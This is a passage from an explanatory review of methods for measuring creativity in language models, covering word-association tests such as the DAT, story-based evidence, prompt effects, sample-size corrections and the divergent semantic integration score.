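Schapiro and colleagues ran the most thorough check so far on whether these tests predict anything. They gave 55 models the DAT, the conditional DAT, Mednick's Remote Associates Test and a newer test called PACE, in which a model produces chains of 20 words, each associated with the one before, and scores higher the further the chains wander. They then compared the scores with seven benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks for comparing models. Three of these measured creative writing:

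- Chatbot Arena's creative writing ranking, in which users vote between two models' responses to prompts that users submit.
- EQ-Bench, in which a Claude model compares responses to 32 writing prompts.
- Mazur's benchmark, in which several model judges rate short stories that have to include certain characters, objects and other elements.

The other four covered the diversity of a model's answers, the combining of unrelated concepts, and scientific ideas.

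They call the plain correlation between a test and a benchmark the test's validity. A high value is not enough to show that a test measures creativity, because more capable models tend to do better at nearly everything. The Arena ranking, for instance, correlates at 0.87 with MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice exam in many subjects. Almost any test that capable models do well on would therefore seem to predict creative writing.

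To remove this effect, Schapiro and colleagues fitted a straight line to predict each model's benchmark score from its exam score, then subtracted the prediction from the actual score. If a model's predicted writing score is 1,350 and its actual score is 1,400, the remainder is +50, so it writes better than its general capability would suggest. They use the term "specificity" for the correlation between creativity test scores and these remainders, which shows whether the test predicts anything that the exam does not.

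This standard is hard to meet on some benchmarks. The exam accounts for about 76% (0.87²) of the variation in Arena scores and leaves 24% unexplained. Even a test that matched the Arena ranking perfectly could have a correlation of only about 0.49 (√0.24) with the unexplained part.

The table shows each test's correlations with the writing benchmarks, before and after this control.

| Test | Arena, before | Arena, after | EQ-Bench, before | EQ-Bench, after | Mazur, before | Mazur, after |
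|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAT | 0.49 | 0.39 | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.61 | 0.68 |
| PACE | 0.71 | 0.41 | 0.71 | 0.30 | 0.76 | 0.52 |
| Remote Associates Test | 0.62 | 0.15 | 0.44 | 0.08 | 0.51 | 0.28 |
| Conditional DAT | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.29 | 0.39 |

The Remote Associates Test has respectable correlations before controlling for general capability, but none is statistically significant afterward. In models, the test seems to measure mostly general capability, which makes sense because each question has one right answer.

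The DAT is the only test that correlates significantly with all three benchmarks both before and after accounting for exam performance. So although a greedy algorithm can beat it, researchers can still use it to learn something about how well models write that an exam would not show. The conditional DAT, which its designers built to fit the definition of creativity better, predicts almost nothing about writing. Its appropriateness component did correlate with the Arena ranking (0.50), which suggests that the final score discards the more useful part.

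The DAT result is less certain than the table suggests. The figures are averages over three sets of embeddings. With GloVe, the set the DAT normally uses, the correlations after controlling for the exam drop to 0.29 on Arena and 0.31 on EQ-Bench, and neither is significant. The Mazur figures come from only about 20 models. Two of the three benchmarks also rely on model judges, which may share the preferences of the models they judge. On Arena, where people vote, the DAT accounts for about 15% (0.39²) of the variation that the exam doesn't explain. One exam can't capture all of a model's general capability, so some of the remaining correlation may reflect capability rather than creativity.

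A correlation across models also can't show whether the ability that the DAT measures contributes to better creative work. To test this, Schapiro and three other colleagues, in *CreativityNeuro* (2026), found the weights (the numbers that training sets inside a network) that mattered most for divergent thinking and amplified them in six models until DAT scores rose. 720 people then rated the models' answers on the Alternative Uses Task and on a task of inventing new challenges. Schapiro and colleagues report that these creativity ratings rose too. This is some evidence of a shared cause, although neither task involved writing a story.

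### Good lists, repeated

A DAT score is calculated from a single list, so it doesn't reflect how often a model repeats words across lists. GPT-5.4 had the highest average score of the 55 models, but at a temperature of 1 it included "quasar" in 39 of its 40 lists. Claude Sonnet 4.6, in fifth place, used "justice" in all 40, even at a temperature of 2. Cohere's Command R+ came 14th, but its most common word, "galaxy", appeared in 7 of 40 lists. It used 351 different words at a temperature of 1, compared with GPT-5.4's 98.

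Further training as an assistant seems to encourage this repetition. Schapiro and colleagues compared five models before and after such training. The average score rose from 77.4 to 81.4, while the number of different words in 40 lists fell from 296 to 97. The smallest model, Llama 3.2 3B, scored 84.0 after training but used only 13 different words in total, so it was giving nearly the same high-scoring list each time.

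Mednick allowed for creativity in a case like this, where a person has a few dominant associations, as long as those associations are unusual. A reader would have reason to complain about "quasar" after seeing it in 40 lists, but not after seeing it in one.

None of the four tests significantly predicted how much a model's answers to the same open-ended prompt differ from one another. The DAT's correlations with two benchmarks that measure this variation were 0.30 and 0.06. With 25 to 27 models, a correlation had to be about 0.4 or higher to be significant, so a weaker link may exist. Still, researchers can't use a model's DAT score to determine whether it will keep writing different stories.

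The Alternative Uses Task has a similar weakness. Moon, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Good human thinking populates AI's semantic blind spots*, compared 240 people's lists of uses for a brick with one list from each of 66 models, measuring how far each list departed from the clusters of ideas that other lists shared. Among people, lists that departed further from these clusters also got higher originality scores from an automatic scorer, with a standardised slope of 0.66 (0 means no relation). Among the models, the slope was −0.01. Moon and colleagues suggest that models vary their wording in ways that earn high scores while repeating the same few ideas, which a scorer that rates one answer at a time cannot detect.

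### Newer and larger models

Haase and colleagues found no sign that models had become more creative in the 18 to 24 months before their tests in early 2025. GPT-4o averaged 77.3 on the DAT, whereas GPT-4 had scored 84.6 in an earlier study's 2023 test. Originality on the Alternative Uses Task had not changed significantly.

The apparent decline in DAT scores is doubtful. GPT-4 and GPT-4o are different models, and the two studies tested them under different conditions. Schapiro and colleagues later gave GPT-4o the DAT with their own prompt and temperatures of 1 to 2, and it averaged 84.5, almost exactly the 2023 figure for GPT-4. Changing the prompt and settings can apparently shift a model's score by as much as the supposed decline. In their data, OpenAI's newer models mostly scored higher, from 78.9 for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 86.3 for GPT-4.1 and 91.7 for GPT-5.4.

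DAT scores have gone up, but creativity may not have, because the word "quasar" appears in so many of the models' lists. *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* (2026) compared models released since 2023 on creative prompts and suggests that LLMs are becoming less creative at open-ended tasks.

Larger models tend to score higher on the DAT, but the gains level off. Zhuo, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Language Models Show Diminishing Returns in Divergent Creativity*, gave the test 700 times to each of 35 models, which ranged from 14 million to 2.4 trillion parameters (weights). Within a model family, a tenfold increase in size went with an average gain of about 1.5 points. But a curve that flattens fitted the scores better than a straight line. Their coefficients imply that the curve peaks at roughly 100 billion parameters and then falls. This type of curve has to turn down somewhere,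 so the flattening is a safer conclusion than the fall.

Zhuo and colleagues found the same flattening when the models wrote plot summaries for 250 films from the title and year. They scored the summaries by the semantic distance between the words. The films were real, however, and larger models may have remembered the actual plots. Developers don't publish the sizes of many closed models, so the researchers had to estimate them, but leaving out the OpenAI and Anthropic models did not change the pattern. The possible explanations they mention include a shortage of new training text and the further training that larger models typically receive.

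Their human average, from 26,585 people, was 80.9, about two and a half points above the figure that Schapiro and colleagues used. The average model in Schapiro and colleagues' study scored 81.1, clearly above the lower human average but only 0.2 points above the higher one. Claims that models outscore people, including those in *Divergent creativity in humans and large language models* (2026), therefore depend partly on which people and which models researchers compare.

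### Moving from one idea to the next

Nath and colleagues looked at the order in which ideas appear, whereas the scores above all describe the finished answer. Someone listing uses for a brick can stay with one kind of idea for a while (break a window, break a lock, crack a nut) or keep switching between kinds (a doll's house, an exercise weight, a coaster). Psychologists call the first pattern persistent and the second flexible, and earlier research found that people can reach original ideas either way.

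Nath and colleagues detected the switches automatically by sorting thousands of answers into categories based on their embeddings. They counted a jump whenever an answer belonged to a different category from the previous one and was far enough from it in meaning. They applied this method to lists of uses for a brick and a paperclip from 220 students and eight models, running each model five times at each of 11 temperatures.

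The models jumped roughly as often as the people did. Among people, persistent and flexible lists were equally original, as in the earlier research, but among models the flexible lists were more original. A person and a model may therefore reach the same score on the Alternative Uses Task in different ways. Temperature didn't affect the number of jumps, so a researcher can't make a model more flexible just by raising it.

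Flexibility was also not very stable between objects. The number of jumps for the brick correlated with the number for the paperclip at 0.42 for people but only 0.22 for models. Llama 3 and Gemini 1.0 Pro went from mostly persistent on the brick to mostly flexible on the paperclip. The 0.22 probably understates the models' consistency, because it compares single lists, which vary at random. But random variation would not easily explain the switch in Llama 3 and Gemini.

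## When a model's writing counts as evidence about the model

A story gives a researcher far more to examine than ten nouns or a list of uses for a brick. But a story is direct evidence only about itself, and any claim about the model that wrote it is an inference. That inference has three premises: writing a story is something the model does, it involves many choices that the prompt leaves open, and a model tends to make some of those choices in a characteristic way. The third premise is the most doubtful, but researchers can test it.

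### From a story to its writer

A questionnaire answer is a self-report and a story is behaviour because researchers score them differently, although both are text that a model produces in reply to a prompt. Researchers treat a high rating for "I have many wild ideas" as a statement about the model, which may be false. They can score a story without believing anything in it. If the narrator of a dull story says she has a wild imagination, that claim shouldn't raise the model's score. The failure of self-reports to predict behaviour is therefore no objection to using stories, which are themselves behaviour.

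In the 2024 version of *Machine Psychology*, Hagendorff and his co-authors warn that a behaviour can have explanations other than the one a researcher has in mind, so experiments need controls to rule them out. They also warn against inferring too much from the absence of a behaviour. People who slip up on an easy sum can usually do arithmetic. Similarly, a model that writes a trite story when asked for "a story" might do better when asked for a strange one. A story is good evidence of what a model tends to write under a given instruction, but weaker evidence of the best it can do.

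The number of open choices depends on the task. *CreativityPrism* (2025) includes a task limited to five sentences that must contain three given words, which leaves little room for a plot. Beguš (2023), in *Experimental narratives*, left nearly everything open. In both of her prompts, a human creates an artificial human. In one, the creator falls in love with it, and in the other, a second human does. The only instruction is to continue the story. The writer has to decide who these people are, where they live, whether the creation loves anyone back and how the story ends.

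### People and models on the same theme

Beguš collected 250 stories from paid online workers in June 2019, before they could have used a chatbot, and 80 from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in March 2023. Each model wrote 20 stories for each prompt at its default settings. She did not try to get better drafts from the models or recruit professional authors. "I was interested in that averageness," she told Jason Pohl of UC Berkeley.

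The people's stories varied greatly in quality, and eight were not stories at all. But 25 dealt with loneliness and 11 with grief, themes that Beguš did not find in the models' stories. The models usually wrote about a brilliant inventor in a futuristic city and a romance that society disapproved of, and ended with a moral the prompts had not asked for, such as "love knows no boundaries".

The argument depends on unprompted choices like these. But a tendency counts as a trait only if it recurs on different occasions, holds across prompts and tasks, and distinguishes one model from another. Beguš's results only partly meet these conditions.

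Every GPT-4 story followed much the same outline. But when Beguš tried GPT-4 again in May 2024, it wrote more dialogue and sometimes chose a real setting, such as San Francisco. A finding about "GPT-4" may therefore apply only to the version tested.

The choice of prompt may also have mattered. Ten of GPT-4's 40 stories included a same-sex couple, eight from the prompt with a separate lover and two from the other. With 20 stories per prompt, chance could produce a gap this large, but only just. Both prompts also had the same theme, so the stories are weak evidence of how GPT-4 would write, for example, a ghost story.

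The choice of characters separated the models better than the plot did. GPT-4 gave 21 of its 40 stories a female inventor, while GPT-3.5 did so in two and often didn't mention a character's gender. GPT-3.5 also wrote none of the same-sex couples. Beguš suspects that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 to be more egalitarian. But when she collected 50 stories from Meta's Llama 3 70B, she found them almost indistinguishable from GPT-4's in structure and outlook. A habit that all models share may be a fact about language models as a group, but it can't show that one is more creative than another.

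Later studies have found both shared and individual habits. *Evaluating LLM Story Generation through Large-scale Network Analysis of Social Structures* (2025) compared over 1,200 stories and found that models write more positive relationships between characters than people do. *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (2026) found that stories from the same model are especially alike, which suggests that each model also has its own habits.

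### Three filters for a trait

Beguš found the models' habits mostly by close reading. Zhao and colleagues, who compared AI agents' self-reports with records of their work, developed a statistical method called A-B-D (Agent Behavioral-Data). It starts with many measurable features and keeps only those that behave like traits.

Zhao and colleagues discarded unsuitable records and took at most 30 from each combination of model, task and harness (the software that connects a model to its tools), which left 27,803 records from 80 models on 12 kinds of task. They computed 318 features of each record. Of these, 107 describe its language, such as the percentage of words that are forms of "we", and 211 describe the agent's actions, such as how often it plans again after evaluating its progress. To get the action features, they had another model, GPT-OSS-120B, label every step.

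A model that mostly handled customer-service conversations might look polite only because of the task, so Zhao and colleagues estimated the average effect of each task and harness on each feature and subtracted it. They then applied three filters in turn.

| Filter | What it checks | Statistic | Minimum | Features left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split-half reliability | The feature repeats within a task | 2r/(1 + r) | 0.70 | 179 |
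| Cross-task consistency | Models keep a similar order on different tasks | Average r over pairs of tasks | 0.30 | 118 |
| Intraclass correlation | The feature separates models | V_between/(V_between + V_within) | 0.10 | 79 |

To measure split-half reliability, Zhao and colleagues randomly split each model's records on each task in half, correlated the averages of the two halves, and applied the Spearman–Brown correction for the smaller size of each half. The correction raises a correlation of 0.6 to 0.75, which passes, and the lowest uncorrected correlation that passes is about 0.54. They repeated the split ten times and averaged the results so that a feature could not pass because of one lucky split.

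A feature can pass this filter and still be specific to one situation. Suppose one model says "please" more than other models when it talks to customers but not when it fixes software. Its use of the word is consistent within each task, but the ranking of models on one task doesn't predict their ranking on the other. To catch such cases, Zhao and colleagues correlated the models' averages on each pair of tasks, then averaged the correlations.

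Zhao and colleagues chose a minimum of 0.30, which looks lenient, because correlations between people's behaviour in different situations rarely exceed that figure. Scores that are only weakly consistent from one task to the next can also give a reliable average. The Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of that average as kr/(1 + (k − 1)r), where k is the number of tasks and r is the correlation between them. With r = 0.3 and 12 tasks, the reliability is 3.6/4.3, or about 0.84.

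The intraclass correlation compares the spread (variance) between models, V_between, with the spread among records from the same model, V_within. Forms of "we" scored 0.49, so about half of the variation in this feature was between models. At the minimum of 0.10, nine-tenths of the variation is among records from the same model, so a single text is very poor evidence about the model that wrote it. By the same formula, averaging 30 texts with an intraclass correlation of 0.10 raises the reliability to about 0.77.

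### What passed the filters

The 79 surviving features comprised 31 about actions and 48 about language. Zhao and colleagues used factor analysis to group them into six factors:

- **Planful:** the agent states its next move at almost every step.
- **Deliberate:** it analyses what it has just observed before acting.
- **Talkative:** it writes full sentences instead of terse notes.
- **Responsible:** it uses words such as "we", "you", "please" and "thanks".
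- **Energetic:** it narrates its own checking, with phrases like "let me check" and "Great".
- **Absolutist:** it uses many words such as "not", "never" and "always".

Zhao and colleagues repeated the whole analysis 12 times, leaving out a different task each time, to see whether the factors depended on any one task. The planful and deliberate factors were almost unchanged every time. The absolutist factor was the least stable and disappeared in one repetition.

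These factors had little to do with how the models described themselves. Their correlations with self-reported Big Five traits averaged 0.11 in absolute value, and none was significant after correcting for the number of tests. The energetic factor, for instance, correlated at 0.07 with self-reported extraversion. Even the 0.11 average overstates the link, because with 60 to 80 models, the absolute correlations between unrelated measures would average about 0.1 by chance.

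A-B-D shows that a model's text can contain stable tendencies of its own, which supports the third premise. But Zhao and colleagues studied the notes and messages that agents produce while they write software, search the web or answer customers, not stories. They found no creativity factor, and none of their six factors matches openness, the Big Five trait closest to creativity. The word-counting program had a curiosity category, but that category ended up in the energetic factor. An agent repairing a database has few chances to be creative in a way that such a program could detect, so the lack of a creativity factor in this study isn't evidence against finding one in fiction.

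A researcher could apply the same filters to stories by replacing the tasks with different prompts and genres. The features might include the average distance between the ideas in a story and how often the model's stories end with a moral. A feature that passed would be a stable habit of the model, but passing would not show whether the habit had anything to do with creativity.

GPT-OSS-120B's labels for the action features gave very repeatable results, and the share of steps labelled as planning had a split-half reliability of 0.96. But when a person labelled 56 of the same steps, the two barely agreed about which ones contained planning. Their kappa, a measure of agreement where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.22 for planning and 0.14 for reasoning. The planful and deliberate factors depend mainly on these two labels. The models clearly differ in something that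 GPT-OSS-120B detects, but it may not be what a person would call planning. The sample was small, with one person and eight records, so the true agreement could be higher or lower.

The name of a measure can also mislead. A model that says "we" and "please" is perhaps polite, but hardly responsible in the everyday sense. In *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, Lin (2025) warns against the "jingle fallacy" of assuming that two things are the same because they share a name, and recommends cautious labels, with new ones for any measure that fails its checks. In a companion review, *From Prompts to Constructs*, Lin (2025) argues that good statistics can't settle what a score refers to. Lin discusses one strict view, on which a measure is valid only if the system has the property and changes in that property cause changes in the score. For creativity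 in stories, the best available evidence of this kind would be an experiment that made a model more creative by some independent standard and found that the text score also rose.

### How much comes from the prompt

The main objection to the argument is that a story reflects its prompt. A user can ask for a cheerful story, a bleak one, or one in the style of Kafka, and a capable model will write it. On this view, the model's apparent character is only its response to an instruction.

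Researchers can measure how far this is true. Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, gave 12 models ten versions of a request for uses for a plastic bottle and ran each version 100 times per model. Software scored the originality of the answers. The variation in the scores divided up as follows:

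| Source of variation in originality | Share |
|---|---|
| Which model answered | 41% |
| Which prompt it received | 36% |
| Particular combinations of model and prompt | 12% |
| Repeated runs of the same model and prompt | 11% |

The prompt affected the scores nearly as much as the model did, so a researcher who gave different prompts to different models could mistake one effect for the other. If every model gets the same prompts, a prompt that raises all the scores equally does not change the models' order. A prompt that helps some models more than others is a bigger problem, because it can change the order. Grok 4.1 came first when the prompt told it that it was the most creative person on the planet, but fell as low as 11th on other prompts. Gemini 3 Pro came first or second on all ten prompts.

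Spelling mistakes, paraphrases and reordered information in the prompt left originality about the same, while instructions to be bold or to avoid generic ideas raised it. It is reassuring that the minor changes had little effect, since trivial rewording could reverse a result in the questionnaire studies.

The figures also show how a researcher should spend a limited budget. When all the models answer the same prompts, the share of the variation in their average scores that reflects lasting differences between them is

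M/(M + C/p + R/(pn))

where M, C and R are the shares for model, combination and repeated run, p is the number of prompts and n is the number of runs per prompt. One run on one prompt gives 0.64. A hundred runs on that prompt raise this only to 0.77, because they can't remove the effect of the particular prompt. Ten prompts with a single run each give 0.95, at a tenth of the cost. The exact numbers would differ for stories. Each response in this study was also a list of about 48 ideas on average, which evens out a good deal of luck, so the scores of single stories might vary more between runs.

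The share attributed to the model doesn't come only from its training. Haase and colleagues used each company's default settings, including temperature, and some commercial systems may add hidden instructions. Longer ideas also tended to get higher originality scores (r = 0.35), although Gemini 3 Pro still ranked first after scores were adjusted for length.

### Life stories written to order

Besides setting a topic or asking for originality, a prompt can tell a model who is writing. In *Stories of Your Life as Others*, Wigler, Tsfasman and Matej Hrkalovic (2026) tested how much of such an instruction shows up in a story. They started with 290 real people who had filled in the HEXACO-60 personality questionnaire and other scales. For each person, Claude Opus 4.6 turned the scores and some biographical facts into a description of about 1,000 words, which opened with something like "You are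 someone who...". GPT-4.1 then played that person in a 24-part interview about their life, producing roughly 8,000 words. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then read only the interview and estimated how the narrator would answer the HEXACO-60.

The recovered scores correlated with the real people's scores at 0.75 on average, ranging from 0.68 for conscientiousness to 0.83 for extraversion. When people take the longer version of the questionnaire twice, about two weeks apart, their two sets of scores correlate at about 0.89. Nine combinations of writer and scorer models gave similar results, between 0.72 and 0.75.

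Wigler and colleagues also checked whether the scorer might have relied on something other than personality. No sentence in the interviews closely copied a questionnaire item. In another test, models had to match each interview to one of five descriptions with all biographical facts removed. Two models that had not helped remove those facts chose correctly 79% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

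This shows that a long narrative can carry detailed information about a set of traits, and that a reader can recover it from the text alone. If a model had a stable disposition of its own, its stories could in principle reveal it.

The same result also strongly supports the objection. GPT-4.1 wrote as 290 different people, and the scorer recovered the personalities in the prompts. Someone who read one of these interviews without knowing about the prompt might wrongly conclude that GPT-4.1 itself was anxious, cold, or modest.

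A model's own character may appear when no one assigns it a personality. Wigler and colleagues asked GPT-4.1, Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast for life stories without giving them a personality description. The narrators were unusually honest, conscientious and unemotional by human standards. They were also more open to experience, scoring 4.3 to 4.7 out of 5, compared with a human average of 3.7. Each model's scores varied much less across repeated runs than across the 290 assigned personalities. The standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) was 0.12 to 0.19 across runs and 0.55 to 0.75 across personalities.

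The default character is fairly steady, but it is largely the same in all three models, much like the plot that GPT-4 and Llama 3 shared. The narrators differed in some ways, such as extraversion, where Grok's scored 4.7 and GPT-4.1's scored 4.0, but these differences come from very few stories. Part of the default may also come from the scorer, a language model with similar training that may tend to rate almost any narrator as honest and conscientious.

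The most useful clue may be that the assigned personalities had almost no effect on sentence length, word count or paragraph structure, although they strongly affected the content of the interviews. For example, more emotional people got more vulnerable narrators (r = 0.74). Average sentence length hardly varied between narrators, whereas it varied widely in the real people's conversations. (Those were short chats, so people's own written life stories would be a fairer comparison with the written interviews.) Features that stay the same when the persona changes are more likely to be traits of the model than features that change with it. Vocabulary was an exception to the stable style, because more open people got narrators with a more varied vocabulary (r = 0.36). A researcher who used varied vocabulary as a sign of a creative model would therefore need to keep the persona constant.

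Models also differed in how fully they took on a personality. The average correlation was 0.74 when GPT-4.1 wrote the interviews and 0.65 when Claude Sonnet 4.6 did. Models might have lasting differences in how strongly they respond to prompts, as Grok's jump on the "most creative person" prompt also suggests.

The objection therefore limits the argument but doesn't refute it. People's behaviour also depends on their situation, yet psychologists still find traits by observing many people in many situations. Hagendorff and his co-authors say that questionnaire results should be treated as a property of a model under a particular prompt, and the same caution makes sense for stories. Anyone who claims that one model writes more creatively than another should say which prompts, personas and settings the claim covers.

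### Counting stories, chats and models

Stories from one model are repeated measurements of the same thing, so although a researcher can easily collect a thousand of them, it is usually a mistake to treat them as 1,000 independent observations. Stories from one chat are even more closely related, because the model writes the later ones with the earlier ones in its context.

For her study, Beguš generated half of the stories one after another in the same browser window. In one of them, GPT-4 wrote about a romance between three characters, and the next story continued it, with the three ending up as friends. Beguš counted the three-way romance and the turn to friendship among the three most innovative ideas in all 80 stories. If the second idea grew out of the first, the two are not independent signs of creativity.

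Survey researchers face the same problem when they interview several people in one household. They use a formula from the statistician Leslie Kish called the design effect, which *GYROval* (2026), a study of cultural values in language models, discusses in the context of testing models:

design effect = 1 + ρ(n − 1)

Here n is the number of stories in each chat, and ρ is the correlation between the scores of stories from the same chat. Dividing the total number of stories by the design effect gives the effective sample size, which is the number of independent stories that would provide as much information.

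Suppose a model writes 1,000 stories in 100 chats of ten, and ρ is 0.3. The design effect is 1 + 0.3 × 9 = 3.7, so the effective sample size is 1,000/3.7, or about 270. A researcher who ignored the correlation would underestimate the margin of error by nearly half. Asking for more stories in each chat would help very little, because 100 chats with this correlation can never be equivalent to more than about 333 independent stories. Starting a new chat for each story removes this problem.

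Stories that answer the same prompt tend to be similar, so counting each one separately can overstate the sample size. *GYROval* cites advice to average the responses to each question first and calculate the margin of error from those averages. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), counting every response separately would have inflated the effective sample size for one measurement more than a hundredfold.

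The 270 stories, or even 1,000 fully independent ones, still come from one model. They can give a precise estimate of how that model writes under those prompts, but they can't show how language models in general write, just as 1,000 stories by Agatha Christie would not be a survey of novelists. Lin calls the error of treating dependent observations as independent "pseudoreplication". Beguš had 250 human writers but only three models, so her study is much better evidence about the variety among people than among models.

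A researcher can compare models by averaging the scores of each model's stories, which makes the sample size the number of models. *GYROval* warns that common corrections for grouped data work poorly with fewer than about 50 groups. With 11 to 20 models, a test that should give a false alarm 5% of the time gives one 8% to 12% of the time. Several versions from one company may also share training data and methods, in which case they are not fully independent. With 20 models, a correlation between a text score and some other measure of creativity has to reach about 0.44 to be statistically significant, however many stories each model writes.

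## Distance between ideas within a story

Researchers can score a model's stories for how far apart the ideas in each story are. According to Mednick's theory, combinations of remote ideas tend to be more creative. Divergent semantic integration (DSI) applies this theory to a whole text. Johnson and colleagues introduced the measure in 2022 and define it as the extent to which a story connects divergent ideas. DSI scores agree well with human ratings of very short stories by people, but much less well with ratings of longer ones. There is little evidence so far on how well DSI works for stories by models.

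### From words to a score

A program calculates DSI in four steps:

1. It splits the story into sentences, and each sentence into words or pieces of words, such as "bath" and "ing".
2. It runs each sentence through BERT, which gives every word an embedding that depends on the rest of the sentence.
3. It calculates the semantic distance between every pair of embeddings in the story.
4. It averages these distances.

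With n embeddings there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so the score is

DSI = 2/(n(n − 1)) × Σ (1 − cos(wᵢ, wⱼ))

where the sum counts each pair once. This is the DAT formula without the factor of 100, applied to a whole story instead of seven nouns.

The equation in Johnson and colleagues' article divides the sum by n, but their description of the method divides it by the number of pairs. The description must be right, because the scores they report are all close to 0.8, even for texts of 2,000 words. Dividing by n would give about 40 for a 100-word story with an average distance of 0.8, and about 80 for a 200-word story with the same average.

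BERT processes a sentence in 24 layers, each of which produces a new embedding for every word. Johnson and colleagues pool the embeddings from layers 6 and 7, so a 60-word story has 120 embeddings, which form 7,140 pairs. They chose these layers partly because scores from the early and middle layers agreed best with human ratings of creativity. If they used the same stories to choose the layers and to test the measure, the results may slightly overstate how well it agrees with human ratings. They also kept common words and punctuation, which BERT uses as context.

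### Two stories about a letter

Johnson and colleagues illustrate the idea with two stories about sending a letter. In one, the writer goes to the post office to send her mother news of the grandchildren. In the other, a grandmother sends a digital letter to an alien species to stop an old war from starting again. They reduce each story to four words in a table and use invented distances.

| Letter to a grandmother | Distance | Letter to aliens | Distance |
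|---|---|---|---|
| letter, grandmother | 0.5 | letter, grandmother | 0.5 |
| letter, family | 0.5 | letter, alien | 0.9 |
| letter, post | 0.2 | letter, war | 0.7 |
| grandmother, family | 0.2 | grandmother, alien | 0.9 |
| grandmother, post | 0.6 | grandmother, war | 0.8 |
| family, post | 0.6 | alien, war | 0.6 |
| **Average (DSI)** | **0.43** | **Average (DSI)** | **0.73** |

Real stories differ far less than this. In one of Johnson and colleagues' studies, 226 people wrote stories with an average DSI of about 0.80 and a standard deviation of less than 0.02, so a difference of 0.01 between two writers can be meaningful. The scores are presumably this close partly because every story contains many of the same ordinary words, such as "the" and "was".

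Johnson and colleagues concede that DSI is meant to capture the distance between ideas but measures the distance between words. A writer can express an original idea in words that often occur together, and DSI would miss it.

### Agreement with human ratings

Johnson and colleagues tested DSI in nine studies with 27 prompts and more than 3,500 short narratives, using six embedding models. (The stories are public, and other researchers have since reused them to study word networks.)

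In the first study, 179 students each wrote a story of about five sentences that included the words "stamp", "letter" and "send", and five raters scored the stories for creativity from 1 to 5. DSI had a correlation of 0.77 with the average rating, so it accounted for 59% of the variation in those ratings. The averaged scores from the other five embedding models, which give a word the same embedding in every context, had a correlation of 0.54. An individual rater's scores had a correlation of 0.84 with the average of all five raters, only slightly higher than DSI's. This comparison favours the rater, whose own score is part of the average.

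However, DSI overlaps with simpler measures. Longer stories got higher ratings, and word count and five measures of vocabulary and readability together accounted for 53% of the variation in ratings. Adding DSI raised this to 66%, so DSI accounted for 13 percentage points that the other measures missed, rather than the full 59.

Researchers most often quote the finding that DSI explains up to 72% of the variance in human creativity ratings. This figure comes from the second study, in which 153 online workers each wrote seven stories from different prompts. For any one prompt, the correlation between DSI and the ratings was only 0.47 to 0.61, which means DSI explained 22% to 37% of the variance. Johnson and colleagues then used factor analysis to estimate what a writer's seven DSI scores had in common, and did the same for the ratings of the seven stories. The correlation between these two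 estimates was 0.85, and squaring it gives the 72%.

This means people whose stories tend to have a high DSI also tend to write stories that readers find creative, once the quirks of particular prompts and raters are removed. It doesn't mean DSI predicts 72% of the variation in ratings of individual stories. Johnson and colleagues also advise caution because the sample was small for this kind of analysis. Later papers often omit these qualifications. For example, *Creativity supports learning through associative thinking* (2025) cites the 72% to justify scoring just three stories per person.

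The same study found that DSI is fairly stable in people, with a reliability of 0.88 for the seven stories together. This implies a reliability of only about 0.51 for one story, by the Spearman–Brown formula.

### Where the agreement is weaker

Across all the prompts, the correlation between DSI and human ratings ranged from 0.09 to 0.77.

| Task | Average length in words | Writers | Correlation with ratings |
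|---|---|---|---|
| Story with "stamp", "letter" and "send" (students) | 60 | 179 | 0.77 |
| Stories with three given words (online workers, seven prompts) | 67–74 | 153 | 0.47–0.61 |
| Stories based on three photographs (four prompts) | 52–65 | 125 | 0.37–0.73 |
| Ideas for a story (ten prompts) | 39–45 | 86 | 0.36–0.59 |
| Stories titled "Frame" or "Glow" | 156–158 | 141–147 | 0.49–0.52 |
| Story titled "2305" or "Execution" | 194 | 202 | 0.43–0.50 |
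| Story about a character with a superpower, first study | 443 | 133 | 0.35 |
| Story about a character with a superpower, second study | 476 | 128 | 0.09 |

The longest stories had the lowest correlations, but the effect of text length on DSI can't explain this. Johnson and colleagues tested that effect by dividing texts of 90, 200 and 2,000 words into random samples of various sizes and calculating the DSI of every sample. Scores rose with sample size at first, but levelled off at about 30, 50 and 200 words respectively. Beyond those points, the samples also ranked the texts almost exactly as the full versions did. The superpower stories were several hundred words long, which is above all three thresholds.

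Johnson and colleagues suggest instead that a longer story gives its writer room for characters, imagery and a distinctive voice, so distance between ideas matters less to readers. This is plausible but untested. The raters in the first superpower study also had a different task, scoring how original the plot was rather than how creative the story was overall. They largely agreed with one another (an individual rater's correlation with the average was 0.83), so unreliable ratings are not the explanation either. DSI still did better than earlier automatic measures, which had explained almost none of the variation in these stories' originality.

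A 500-word story by a model is much closer in length to the superpower stories than to the five-sentence ones. So even if models wrote exactly as people do, the 0.77 from the five-sentence stories would be a poor guide to how well DSI would work on the model's story.

The choice of words in the prompt may also matter. For the seven three-word prompts, correlations with ratings were 0.54 to 0.61 when the words were fairly close in meaning, such as "petrol", "diesel" and "pump", and 0.47 to 0.55 when they were far apart, such as "gloom", "payment" and "exist". Distant words put some semantic distance into every story, so the score may depend less on the writer.

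The raters' expertise made little difference to how closely DSI matched their ratings. Ten experts, most with graduate degrees in creative writing or English, rated the stories titled "2305" or "Execution", as did 108 novices and four groups with intermediate expertise, including English teachers. DSI had a correlation of 0.43 with the experts' ratings and 0.46 with the novices', and the differences between groups were not reliable.

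To check for bias against second-language writers, Johnson and colleagues compared 119 Hispanic writers who had learned English as a second language with 107 white native speakers. DSI correlated with human ratings at 0.52 for the second-language writers and 0.66 for the native speakers, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Raters found the two groups equally creative, but the second-language writers had slightly higher DSI scores (0.803 compared with 0.799). The two groups did equally well on an English vocabulary test, so these results may not apply to less fluent writers.

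### Models' word lists

The most detailed comparison of models and people using DSI is *Divergent creativity in humans and large language models*, by Bellemare-Pepin, Lespinasse and colleagues (2026). They began with the DAT, which asks for unrelated nouns, and used the results to choose models for the writing tasks.

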